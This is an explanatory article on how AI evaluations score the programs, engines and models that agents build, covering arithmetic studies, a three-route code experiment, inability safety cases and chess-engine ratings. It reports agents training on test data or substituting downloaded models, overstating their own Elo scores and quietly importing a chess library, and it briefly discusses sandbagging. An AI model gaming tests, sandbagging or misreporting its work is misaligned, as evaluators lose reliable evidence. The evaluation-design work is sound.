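# Evaluation designs that score the tools and models an AI agent produces

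## Why evaluators score what an agent builds

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do. Most evaluations ask a language model, a program that generates text, questions and grade its replies. Others give the model a computer, ask it to build something that does the task, such as a program or a smaller trained model, and grade what it built. A model can do badly on one kind of test and well on the other. For example, it may get long multiplication wrong when it answers directly but write a program that gets it right.

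Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured how well models multiply without running code. They rated each problem by its arithmetic load, the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of nonzero digits. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 8 × 8 = 64, and two such five-digit numbers have a load of 100. They then fitted a curve for each model to predict accuracy from load. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the curve predicts about 68% accuracy on the four-digit problems and under 1% on the five-digit ones. Yet any current model can write the one line of Python that multiplies these numbers exactly.

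In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three simple arithmetic tasks. The models averaged 46.2% when they reasoned in words and 86.2% when Python ran code they had written. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short script. It still made mistakes when it skipped the script or miscopied the result, so a correct program does not guarantee a correct answer.

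Models can now solve much harder arithmetic problems unaided than they could in 2023. *xVal* (2023), a paper on how models encode numbers, cites figures from Dziri and colleagues showing that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right that year and none of the five-digit ones. In the tests by Balter and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100 and began to make them only near 360, roughly two ten-digit numbers. It used at least ten times as much output text as the other models to do this. A limit on how much a model may write therefore matters even when the model builds nothing.

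### The terms

A model takes the direct route when it produces the answer itself, and the build route when it builds an artifact that produces the answer. A model's indirect capability is what it can get done through artifacts it builds, within a stated budget. The budget limits a run's wall-clock time, hours on GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), text generated, money, data and attempts. The definition includes a budget because a model that fails to build a working artifact in an hour may succeed in a day. The gain from building is the difference in score between the build route and a named comparison route. The formulas are in "Estimating how much the build route adds".

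A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text competently but often fails to do what a user asks. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. Fine-tuning on requests and good responses produces an instruction-tuned model. Post-training is the general name for the work that follows the first stage.

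Post-training can raise a model's test scores substantially. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out post-training, gives scores for two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base model averaged 4.5% over seven tests, and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version averaged 44.8%. On a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 21.1% and 82.2%. An agent that closes part of that gap has built something useful, even if it never answers a test question itself.

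A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold is software that turns some of that text into commands, runs them, returns the output to the model and repeats. The model and its scaffold together make an agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that evaluators should often assess the complete system, including its tools, memory and permissions, because tools may supply functions that the model cannot perform on its own.

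Current agents can do the engineering needed to build tools and models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents fixed faults, managed GPUs and ran heavy computations without human help. They did poorly at judging which research was worth pursuing, but this matters less when the task has a clear score to improve.

A run is one complete attempt, from reading the task to handing in the artifact. During a run, the agent can often check a proxy score, such as its artifact's accuracy on practice questions. The final grade should come from a held-out test, whose items the agent can't see or get scores on while it builds. Otherwise the agent could try many versions and keep the one that happens to fit those items. Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into the data used to build the artifact.

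Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes them. Training again with a new seed shows how much the result varies with those choices, but measuring how much the agent's own decisions vary requires running the agent again.

### What the agent hands in

A file of predictions is the simplest thing to grade, because the evaluator only has to compare it with the correct answers. But the agent needs the test questions to produce the file, so only the answers stay secret. The file also doesn't show how the agent made the predictions. It may have trained a model to produce them, or it may have read the questions and answered them one by one itself. To tell which, the evaluator also needs the agent's code and logs.

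When an agent builds a program, the evaluator can choose the test inputs after the agent has finished. A multiplication program that works on four-digit numbers should also work on forty-digit ones, but a stored list of answers will not. The evaluator can also read the source, measure speed and memory use, and cut off network access to make sure the program is not passing the questions to another model.

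Model weights also run on fresh inputs, so the evaluator can test them on tasks that the agent was not trying to improve. But the evaluator cannot tell what data a model was trained on by reading its billions of weights. *PostTrainBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents get ten hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, to improve a base model. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), the agent also receives a target benchmark and a way to score itself, and has to find data, choose a training method, train the model and try again. Some agents trained on the test set, and some downloaded an existing instruction-tuned model instead of training their own. A good score would not reveal either problem, so the evaluator needs separate checks (described in "Copied test data and swapped models").

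If the agent submits a dataset, the evaluator trains a model on it. The evaluator can use the same training procedure for every agent's data, so that differences in score come from the data and from chance, and can repeat the training with new seeds to estimate how much scores vary by chance. The evaluator can also search the data for test items. However, the evaluator has to pay for the training, and the score no longer reflects how well the agent itself can train a model.

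### Inability arguments

Safety decisions are one reason evaluators care about the build route. Developers and governments use evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to release, and the case for release often includes an inability claim, that the model cannot do something dangerous. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines inability strictly, as the model being unable to perform the action even if it had sufficient motivation and nothing else stood in its way. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says in its summary *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

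A team from the Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, made the argument explicit for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). They wrote it as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. This one starts from the broad claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

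| Step | Example in the template | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model: an attacker, a method and a target | The system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure | The evaluators have covered the easiest ways to cause serious harm |
| Proxy task | Exercises in which the solver must find a string hidden in a practice system | Failure at the exercises implies failure at the real attack |
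| Evaluation setting | A person using the model by chat, or an agent working alone or with some human oversight | The settings cover the ways in which an attacker would use the model |
| Result | The system does not raise a non-expert to the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice" | The evaluators drew out the ability that the risk model calls for |

Each claim in the right-hand column needs its own support. To set the threshold, for example, evaluators need to know how real non-experts and apprentices score without the model. The template also records defeaters, specific reasons a claim might fail. One is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly.

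Testing only a model's direct answers can underestimate what it can do with the tools and models it builds. Suppose an attack requires exact arithmetic on fifty-digit numbers. An evaluator asks a model to multiply such numbers, finds that it gets almost every product wrong, and concludes that it can't carry out the attack. That conclusion is wrong if the model can run Python. Evaluators are unlikely to make this mistake about arithmetic, because they know computers can multiply. The mistake is much easier to make when the attack requires a specialised model that takes ten hours to train on a GPU, and no one has checked whether the agent can train it.

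*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* separates direct inability arguments, which test the whole dangerous task, from indirect ones, which show that the model lacks a skill the task requires. ("Indirect" here describes the evidence, not the capability.) Indirect arguments are especially vulnerable because an artifact may be able to supply the missing skill, in which case the model's own lack of it proves little.

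Goemans and colleagues saw part of this problem. They recommend automated evaluations because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the model, and that agent could be more capable than the attacker typing questions into a chat window. The same reasoning applies to whatever the agent builds. An agent test with no GPU and a thirty-minute limit covers short programs but not trained models. Fine-tuning the model under test, which the template recommends for demanding cases, does not help much either, because it changes that model's own weights and does not show whether the model can produce a second, specialised one.

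### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A more fundamental objection applies to every claim that a model cannot do something, whichever route the evaluators test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability, since a model that completes a task can do at least that much, but cannot establish upper bounds. When a model fails, a different prompt, more training or a better scaffold might have led to success, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best method.

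Their main example concerns buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. In CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. Project Naptime later put a new scaffold around the same model, which then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The first result had therefore understated the model's capability by 95 percentage points.

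The disagreement is easier to follow in symbols. Let $s(e)$ be the score that a model reaches under a method of use $e$, let $T$ be the methods that the evaluators tried and let $E$ be those open to an attacker. If the attacker can do everything the evaluators did, then

$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \le \max_{e \in E} s(e).$$

Evaluators measure the left side, but the safety decision depends on the right. To conclude that the model stays below a dangerous score $\theta$, they must assume that the two sides differ by at most some margin $\delta$ and show that the left side plus $\delta$ is below $\theta$. Leaving the build route out of $T$ widens the gap by an unknown amount. Including it removes one source of error, but the test still covers only the budget the evaluators allowed.

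The reply to the objection is that strong elicitation, a thorough search for the model's best performance, can make such an assumption reasonable. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until returns diminish and no known method would predictably bring a large gain. They also propose cautious thresholds, which in effect allow for a larger $\delta$. They accept that this can fail, for example when a state has better private training data than the evaluators.

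Barnett and Thiergart qualify their general claim by accepting that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of people misusing an existing model, provided that the evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of it. They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but those advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the weights.

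An upper bound on misuse is possible, but it holds only for particular attackers with particular resources, and evaluators have to revisit it as scaffolds and training methods improve. The margin matters most for models that score close to the threshold, so the AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach it. In build tests, the bound also depends on how much time and compute the agent gets. If an agent fails to train a working model in ten hours on one GPU, that is weak evidence about an attacker who can rent a hundred GPUs for a month.

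The reply is much weaker when a system acts on its own aims. Such a system might sandbag (deliberately do badly on the test) and might use methods that no human evaluator had thought to try. Fine-tuning can expose some hidden abilities, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators cannot train a model on examples of an attack that nobody has invented yet.

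## Answering in words, simulating code and running code: a three-route experiment

When a model scores higher with Python than without it, the gain could come from writing a program instead of prose, or from having an interpreter work out the answer instead of the model. Writing a program might make the model more careful about its method, in which case it should do better even if nobody runs the program. Or the model might already know the right method but make mistakes carrying out the steps.

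Tong and colleagues, whose arithmetic scores appeared in the previous section, designed their experiment to distinguish between these explanations and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

### The three routes

In the first route, called "words" here, the evaluators forbid code and ask the model for its reasoning and an answer. In the second, "simulation", the model writes a Python function and, without running it, traces in text what it would do and gives the answer it reaches. In the third, "execution", the evaluators run that same function in Python and take its return value as the answer.

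Suppose the problem is to find the shortest round trip through seven towns. With the starting town fixed, there are 720 possible orders. A model reasoning in words might compare a few promising ones. In simulation, it might write a loop that measures all 720, then try to work out the loop's output without running it. In execution, Python runs the code and measures all 720.

The model works out the answer when it reasons in words or simulates a program it has written. In the execution route, a computer runs that same program. Comparing words with simulation therefore measures the effect of writing code, and comparing simulation with execution measures the effect of running it. By the definitions used here, simulation belongs to the direct route because the model produces the answer itself.

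The test set had 1,113 problems across 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, searching, string matching, geometry and problems on networks. Some tasks were NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always finds the exact answer. Six models attempted each problem under three seeds, giving 1,113 × 3 × 6 = 20,034 sets of results, each with one outcome per route.

The models averaged 17.21% when they answered in words, 17.37% when they wrote code and simulated running it, and 48.84% when the code was run. Simulation beat words by 0.15 percentage points (calculated before rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61, so writing code made almost no difference on average. Running the code nearly tripled the score, beating simulation by 31.47 points, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71.

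The pattern held for each model. Gains from running code ranged from about 24 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 37 for Codestral. Writing code without running it sometimes had a small effect. GPT-4o mini did 1.2 points worse in simulation than in words, and Codestral did 0.8 points better, so some small effects cancel out in the average.

### What the disagreements show

Simulation and execution start from the same program, so each comparison has four possible outcomes: both succeed, both fail, only simulation succeeds, or only execution succeeds. Tong and colleagues report figures for the two outcomes in which only one route succeeded. The other two figures can be calculated by subtraction.

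| | Execution right | Execution wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation right | 15.76% | 1.61% | 17.37% |
| Simulation wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% | 82.63% |
| Total | 48.84% | 51.16% | 100% |

The cases that both routes got right count equally towards both scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$(15.76 + 33.08) - (15.76 + 1.61) = 33.08 - 1.61 = 31.47.$$

At least one of the two routes solved 15.76 + 33.08 + 1.61 = 50.45% of cases. Always choosing the route with the right answer would therefore gain only 1.61 percentage points over always using execution.

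The McNemar test looks only at the disagreements. If the two routes were equally good, a disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin. Here about 6,627 disagreements favoured execution and about 323 favoured simulation. The usual test statistic squares the difference between these counts and divides it by their sum:

$$\frac{(6627 - 323)^2}{6627 + 323} \approx 5700.$$

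With a fair coin, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The test comparing answering in words with simulating code gave a p-value of 0.39, so two equally good routes would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time.

The comparisons are not independent, although the coin analogy treats them as if they were. Each problem appears 18 times, once for each combination of model and seed, and a problem that is easy to program and tedious to trace will favour execution in most of them. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 1,113 problems at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and including all 18 comparisons each time a problem is drawn. It then recalculates the gap and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps gives the interval.

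Treating all 20,034 comparisons as independent would give a margin of about 0.7 points either way. The published interval is about 2.3 points either way, which is roughly the precision of 1,900 independent comparisons. The interval also treats the 40 tasks as fixed, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be on a different selection of tasks. It doesn't cover an agent that can test and revise its program either, because evaluating such an agent requires repeated runs (see "How much scores vary from run to run").

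The same table shows how well the models traced their own programs. Let $C$ be the event that the program returns the right answer when Python runs it, $e$ the chance that simulation fails when the program is right, and $r$ the chance that simulation succeeds when the program is wrong. Then

$$\text{gap} = \Pr(C)\,e - \Pr(\text{not } C)\,r.$$

From the table, $e$ is 33.08 / 48.84, or 68%, and $r$ is 1.61 / 51.16, or 3%. The models had written a correct program nearly half the time, and in two thirds of those cases they still gave the wrong answer. They almost never reasoned their way around a fault in the program. Even the 3% may overstate how often they did, because a model could ignore its program and answer from the question.

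### Does prose contain anything that code leaves out?

Tong and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that code should be no worse than prose as a way of writing down a solution. They split what the model writes into a core, which determines the answer, and incidental detail, such as variable names or turns of phrase. They assume that prose has all the incidental variation of code plus some extra noise $\eta$, which says nothing about the answer. For a linear predictor that gives weights $v$ to the incidental detail, the difference in expected squared error is then

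$$R_{\text{code}} - R_{\text{words}} = -\,v^\top \mathbb{E}[\eta\eta^\top]\,v \le 0.$$

The conclusion follows quickly from the assumption that prose adds only noise, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. Language models are also not linear predictors. The argument gives some intuition for the result, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

One such experiment translated the models' programs back into prose. A model then answered each question given no reasoning, its original prose reasoning, or the prose translation of its program. Across the models tested, scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of prose. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% from the question alone, 52.0% with the translated program and 56.5% with its original reasoning. It scored lower with the translation than with its original reasoning in all seven versions of the test, by as much as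 13 points when the translator had no examples to follow. Either the program lacked something useful that was in the original prose, or the translation lost it.

### Which problems produce the gap

The gap varies widely across the 40 tasks. Tong and colleagues group the tasks by how the number of steps in a standard algorithm grows with input size, $n$.

| Type of task | Problems | Words | Simulation | Execution |
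|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (arithmetic) | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Grows with log *n* (binary search) | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Grows with *n* | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Grows with *n*² | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Three other groups | 106 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

NP-hard problems make up a third of the set and contribute more than half of the total gap. They suit programs especially well because Python had access to scientific libraries, including PuLP, which sends optimisation problems to a solver. A model can call the solver in a few lines of code, but to simulate those lines faithfully it would have to carry out the solver's search itself. Part of the gain from execution therefore comes from software that other people wrote. That gain still counts for an evaluator who wants to know what a model can get done, because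 an attacker can install the same libraries.

The zeros in the last row are more likely due to how the tasks specify the answer than to their difficulty. These groups include sorting, and any of the six models can write a program that sorts a list. Leaving out these 106 problems would raise the overall gap from 31.5 to about 35 points.

Tong and colleagues varied difficulty within a task by making the numbers longer or the tables larger. Their plots show that as difficulty rose, scores for answering in words and simulating code fell, while scores for running code stayed much higher, so the gap widened. They also describe a regression that lets the effect of difficulty on the chance of success differ by route.

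Compounding errors would produce this pattern. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake spoils the answer, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, that is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models do worse than this formula predicts. Their accuracy per step fell as the steps went on, even when researchers gave them the plan and the knowledge they needed, partly because they made more mistakes when their context contained earlier ones. An interpreter does not lose accuracy this way, although a longer computation can still run out of time.

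### Stronger models

The six models were small or old by 2026 standards, and better models might not need Python. Tong and colleagues ran a smaller test of two stronger models on 350 problems, and both scored highest when running code. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% answering in words, 41.4% simulating code and 54.0% running it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%.

These percentages leave out some of the problems. GPT-5.4's execution score covers 324 of the 350. It would have scored 50.0% if every missing result was wrong and 57.4% if every one was right. Its gain over words was therefore between 7 and 15 points, less than half the average gain in the main experiment. For Claude Opus 4.6, the execution score covers only 138 problems, and the same calculation gives a range of 31% to 91%, which is too wide to show whether execution helped. The apparent 21-point advantage of simulation over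 words is also uncertain, because the simulation score covers 158 problems and the words score covers 330.

Better evidence on simulation comes from Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. They gave models finished programs, mostly programming contest solutions, and asked them to predict, without tools, what each program would print for a short-running input and a longer-running one. The correct answers came from running the programs, so any wrong answer was a failure of simulation.

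GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 93.0% right on the shorter runs and 77.0% on the longer ones. With reasoning at its lowest setting, it got 46.2% and 32.9%. In the formula above, $e$ was 7% and 23% with high reasoning, compared with 68% for the models in the three-route experiment. The programs differ, so the comparison is rough, but newer models can clearly trace code much better if they have room to write out the steps.

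The drop on longer runs persisted across models. In 2,397 matched pairs of Python questions, moving from the shorter run to the longer one turned a right answer into a wrong one 528 times and a wrong answer into a right one 147 times, a net drop in accuracy of 15.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of cluster bootstrap as before, resampling whole programs instead of problems, and got an interval from 12.1 to 20.1. Run length may not be the only cause, because the longer inputs also changed the values and the paths the programs took. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as programs made more decisions while running, though Gemini 3 Pro's did not.

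Some ordinary software remains almost impossible for the models to trace, even though running it gives the answer at once. On 30 inputs to a routine from NetworkX, a public library for analysing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly. The other six combinations of model and reasoning setting answered none correctly.

Developers can also train models to simulate code. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training on about 80 million plain-language accounts of what Python functions did when they ran. But a test of how well a model simulates programs is a poor guide to how well it builds them. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment at Meta in which training on records of running programs raised a small model's score at predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score at fixing faults in real software barely changed,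 from 18.6% to 18.4%.

The three-route experiment also understates what an agent could do by writing programs, because the model wrote each program once and never saw the result. About 30% of the classified execution failures were syntax errors, crashes or timeouts, which an agent with an interpreter would notice and could try to fix. In the other 70%, the program ran but returned a wrong answer, which is harder to catch.

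### Reasoning training as a rival to code

Developers can also raise a model's direct score by using reinforcement learning to teach it to write long chains of reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A model trained to reason this way is called a reasoning model. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary models that are given a Python interpreter.

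In one task, Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target between 1 and 100, using each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Answering in words, DeepSeek V3 solved 22.1% of these puzzles, and DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model built from V3, solved 84.2%.

The researchers then let V3 write and run code over up to ten turns, seeing the output each time. It scored 12.6%, worse than before. They improved on this with a method called CodeAdapt, which lets the model learn from five practice problems without changing its weights. The model attempts each practice problem six times. CodeAdapt keeps the three best attempts at each and tries them as worked examples on the other four problems. The two examples that help most then go into the prompt for the real test.

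| Ordinary model | Words | Code, no examples | CodeAdapt | Matching reasoning model, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 22.1% | 12.6% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.8% | 27.4% | 98.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 94.7% | 37.9% | 87.4% | 94.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 5.3% | 47.4% | 100.0% | 60.0% |

Three of the four models did worse with an interpreter when they had no examples of how to use it. An evaluator who tested only this condition would have concluded that code didn't help DeepSeek V3 with Countdown and missed a gain of almost 50 points.

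Some of that gain came from the examples rather than the code. V3's score rose from 22.1% to 50.5% when it received examples chosen in the same way but had to reason in words, and adding code raised it to 71.6%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, examples without code raised the score by only 2 points, and nearly all of the improvement came with code.

Whether code still beats reasoning training depends on the task. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the four ordinary models averaged 35.0% when answering in words and 48.8% with CodeAdapt, while the reasoning models averaged 71.8%. These problems usually need an insight before there is anything to compute. On logic puzzles, CodeAdapt and the reasoning models tied at about 73%. On Collie, a test of writing text to exact constraints, CodeAdapt scored 53.6% and the reasoning models 39.5%. A program can easily check constraints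 such as the number of words in a sentence, which are easy to get wrong otherwise.

The choice of comparison can change the sign of the result. On Countdown, V3 with CodeAdapt scores 49.5 points higher than V3 answering in words, but 12.6 points lower than R1 answering in words. The section "Estimating how much the build route adds" discusses which comparison to use. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for the reasoning models with an interpreter, the combination that matters most for current systems. Their results show that code and reasoning training can substitute for each other on some tasks, but not how much code adds to a model that already has reasoning training.

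### Scores with and without tools

Developers sometimes publish a model's scores on the same test with and without tools. The difference usually measures several things together, not only what code adds for the newest models.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by subject experts, is a common example. A third-party summary of Anthropic's results, *Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included code execution, web search, web page access and a way to condense earlier work so that an attempt could run to 3 million tokens. The 7.9-point difference could come from calculating an answer, finding a fact online or having more tokens to work with. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and marked answers wrong when a review confirmed that the model had looked them up. These measures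 address one form of cheating, but they don't separate the effect of search from the effect of code.

Two total scores also don't show how many questions the model got right only with tools or only without them. A gain of 7.9 points could mean that the model solved an extra 7.9% of the questions with tools and lost none, or that it gained 20% and lost 12.1%. For a claim that a model can't do something, the percentage gained matters most, because an attacker can try both ways and keep whichever works. Evaluators need question-by-question results to calculate it.

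Pairs of scores that readers assemble from different sources are even weaker evidence. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists GPT-5.5 at 52.2% on the exam with tools, and There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists it at 41.4% with step-by-step reasoning. The 10.8-point difference is plausible, but the two tests may have used different settings.

For the newest models, a benchmark score may be published only with tools or only without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, in its launch tables of September 2026, reports 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and no score without them. For ScreenSpot-Pro, it reports only a score without tools, 92.7%. Each score is the highest at any level of reasoning effort, so even if both scores were published, they could come from different levels.

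A cleaner test would give the same model the same questions and token limit twice, adding only an offline interpreter the second time. Evaluators would still have to read the logs to learn what the code did. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) observe in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* that when models mix prose with code, the code often just checks an answer the model has already reached in words. Such checks can raise the score by catching mistakes. In the execution route of the three-route experiment, however, the program had to produce the answer.

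## Game-playing programs written by language models

To grade a game-playing program, an evaluator needs opponents rather than the list of correct answers used to grade an arithmetic program. The games produce positions that nobody prepared in advance, and the evaluator can always match a strong program with a stronger opponent, so scores don't bunch at 100%.

Chess also lets evaluators check correctness and strength separately. In a test called perft, a chess program, or engine, counts every sequence of legal moves to a given depth. From the starting position, White has 20 moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so a correct engine counts exactly 400 sequences at depth two. Passing perft shows that an engine implements the rules correctly, but evaluators need a rating to measure how well it plays.

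### Elo ratings

The Elo system turns game results into one number per player. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A player rated 2000 has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5}) = 0.76$ against a player rated 1800, or 76 points from 100 games. A rating lead of 400 raises the expected score to 0.91.

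Evaluators run the formula backwards. Suppose a new engine scores 30 points from 40 games against an opponent on 1800. Its share of the points, $s$, is 0.75, so the difference in rating is $400 \log_{10}(s/(1-s)) = 191$ and the estimate is 1991. The standard error for $N$ games is about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10 \cdot \sqrt{N s (1-s)}},$$

which is 63 here, so the 95% interval extends about 124 points either way. With ten games it would be twice as wide. If the engine wins or loses every game, the formula gives no finite rating at all, only the information that the engine is much stronger or much weaker than its opponent.

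A rating also depends on the pool of players used to calculate it. A chess engine rated 1800 against other engines and a person rated 1800 on a website may not be equally strong, because their ratings come from different sets of games.

### Chess engines in 17 languages

In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, produce 34 chess engines. The agents wrote 29 from scratch, in 17 programming languages. The other five included translations of an existing engine.

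Acher began most sessions with a short request in which he named the language and asked for a measured Elo rating, but did not specify how to represent the board, search for moves or judge a position. After that, he installed missing tools, reported errors and asked for a better rating. He did not suggest algorithms, and none of the 374 follow-up prompts checked later named one. Sessions had no fixed budget and ended when the engine could play full games and its rating had stopped improving.

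The agents chose how to measure their engines' strength and usually played the first test games within the first two prompts. The ratings they calculated are a proxy score, and most were too high, typically by 200 to 1,100 points. The agents played too few games, often 10 to 30 per opponent, and allowed as little as a twentieth of a second per move. They also relied on a setting that limits Stockfish, a leading free engine, to a chosen rating. On the study's hardware, Stockfish set to 2400 played at about 2050, so an agent whose engine matched it would overrate that engine by about 350 points.

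When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the agents' own tests for 11 engines, nine of the ratings came out within 150 points of the original claims. The repeated ratings still averaged 348 points above the independent ones, so bad luck doesn't explain the errors. An inflated rating also affects the engine, because the agent uses the rating to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. One C engine's session ended after four prompts with a claimed rating between 1670 and 1972, but its independent rating was 1402.

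For the independent ratings, every engine that supported the standard chess protocol played the same five opponents: two engines with published ratings, Rustic (1820) and Asymptote (2150), and Stockfish at three levels. Each player had 120 seconds per game plus one second per move. About a dozen engines lost every game, so the researchers also had the engines play each other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make all the observed results most likely.

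| Language | Agent | Agent's own claim | Independent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Claude Code | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 |
| Rust, later attempt | Claude Code | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 |
| Ruby | Claude Code | 1840 | 1753 ± 55 |
| Rust, using a chess library | Codex | 2043 | 1723 ± 103 |
| Python | Codex | 1800 | 1616 ± 55 |
| Java | Codex | 1806 | 1509 ± 131 |
| C | Claude Code | 1997 | 1440 ± 193 |
| x86-64 assembly | Codex | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 |
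| Ruby | Codex | 920 | 1346 ± 72 |
| SQL | Claude Code | 900–1020 | 523 ± 297 |

The two Java engines are 587 points apart, which gives the stronger one an expected score of 97% against the other. The gap is 407 points in Ruby and 266 between the best and worst Rust engines. An evaluator who had seen only one Java session could have reported an engine at the level of a weak club player or a strong one, depending on the session. These gaps can't be attributed to chance alone, because the sessions also differed in agent, model and number of prompts (see "How much scores vary from run to run"). Higher spending did not reliably produce stronger engines. At a fixed price per token, the best Java engine cost about $2 and took three prompts, while a COBOL engine that reached 1365 cost about $474.

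Translating an engine gives clearer evidence of how the programming language affects its rating. Codex translated the best Java engine into Rust and COBOL. The Rust version reached a rating of 1922 and the COBOL version 1404, although both had the same design. A slower program examines fewer positions before its time runs out, but speed alone doesn't determine the rating. The fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million positions a second and the Python engine about 42,000, yet both C engines had lower ratings than the Python engine in the table.

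Seven engines have no independent rating, mostly because of the test conditions. Three were written in CSS, the language that styles web pages, and ran only in a browser. Two others, one in TeX (a typesetting language) and one in Brainfuck (a language with eight commands), could play legal chess but took over 30 seconds per move and lost on time.

### Checking for copied code

Public code contains many chess engines, so a strong engine from an agent might be a copy. Acher and Jézéquel looked for four signs of copying: chess libraries among the declared dependencies, imports of those libraries in the engine's core files, constants and function names distinctive of well-known engines, and statements in the agent's transcript such as "ported from". They counted only the core files, because an agent may reasonably use a chess library to run test games.

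Of the 29 engines, 27 passed. One that did not pass was the Codex Rust engine in the table, which took its board and legal moves from a public library and added its own search and evaluation. The other was a CSS engine by Codex. Its early drafts quietly imported the existing python-chess library to handle the rules and generate moves, and used CSS only to draw the board. After the researchers objected, Codex wrote a second version that used only CSS. Neither version affected the ratings, since the CSS engines never played the panel.

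The audit can miss borrowed chess code because its list of distinctive constants is short and hand-picked. It also does not check whether the program meets the rest of the request. Codex's Brainfuck engine passed the audit and reached a rating of 1299, although part of its logic was in Python. In the corresponding Claude Code session, Acher asked whether the chess logic could just be written in Python, and the agent argued for keeping it in Brainfuck. Claude Code's engine was one of those too slow to rate.

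A closer comparison supports the finding that the agents did not paste in existing code. The researchers extracted the quiescence search from 26 engines. This routine keeps looking ahead through captures so that the engine does not judge a position halfway through an exchange. All 26 versions followed the same five steps, but those in different languages usually shared only 15–30% of their vocabulary. Eleven also used a cut-off of 9 to 9.5 pawns, the value in an article on the Chess Programming Wiki. This is weaker evidence of a common source than Acher and Jézéquel suggest, because players conventionally value a queen at nine pawns. Still, the agents were plainly drawing on decades of published chess knowledge, even where they wrote every line themselves.

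### Models that choose their own moves

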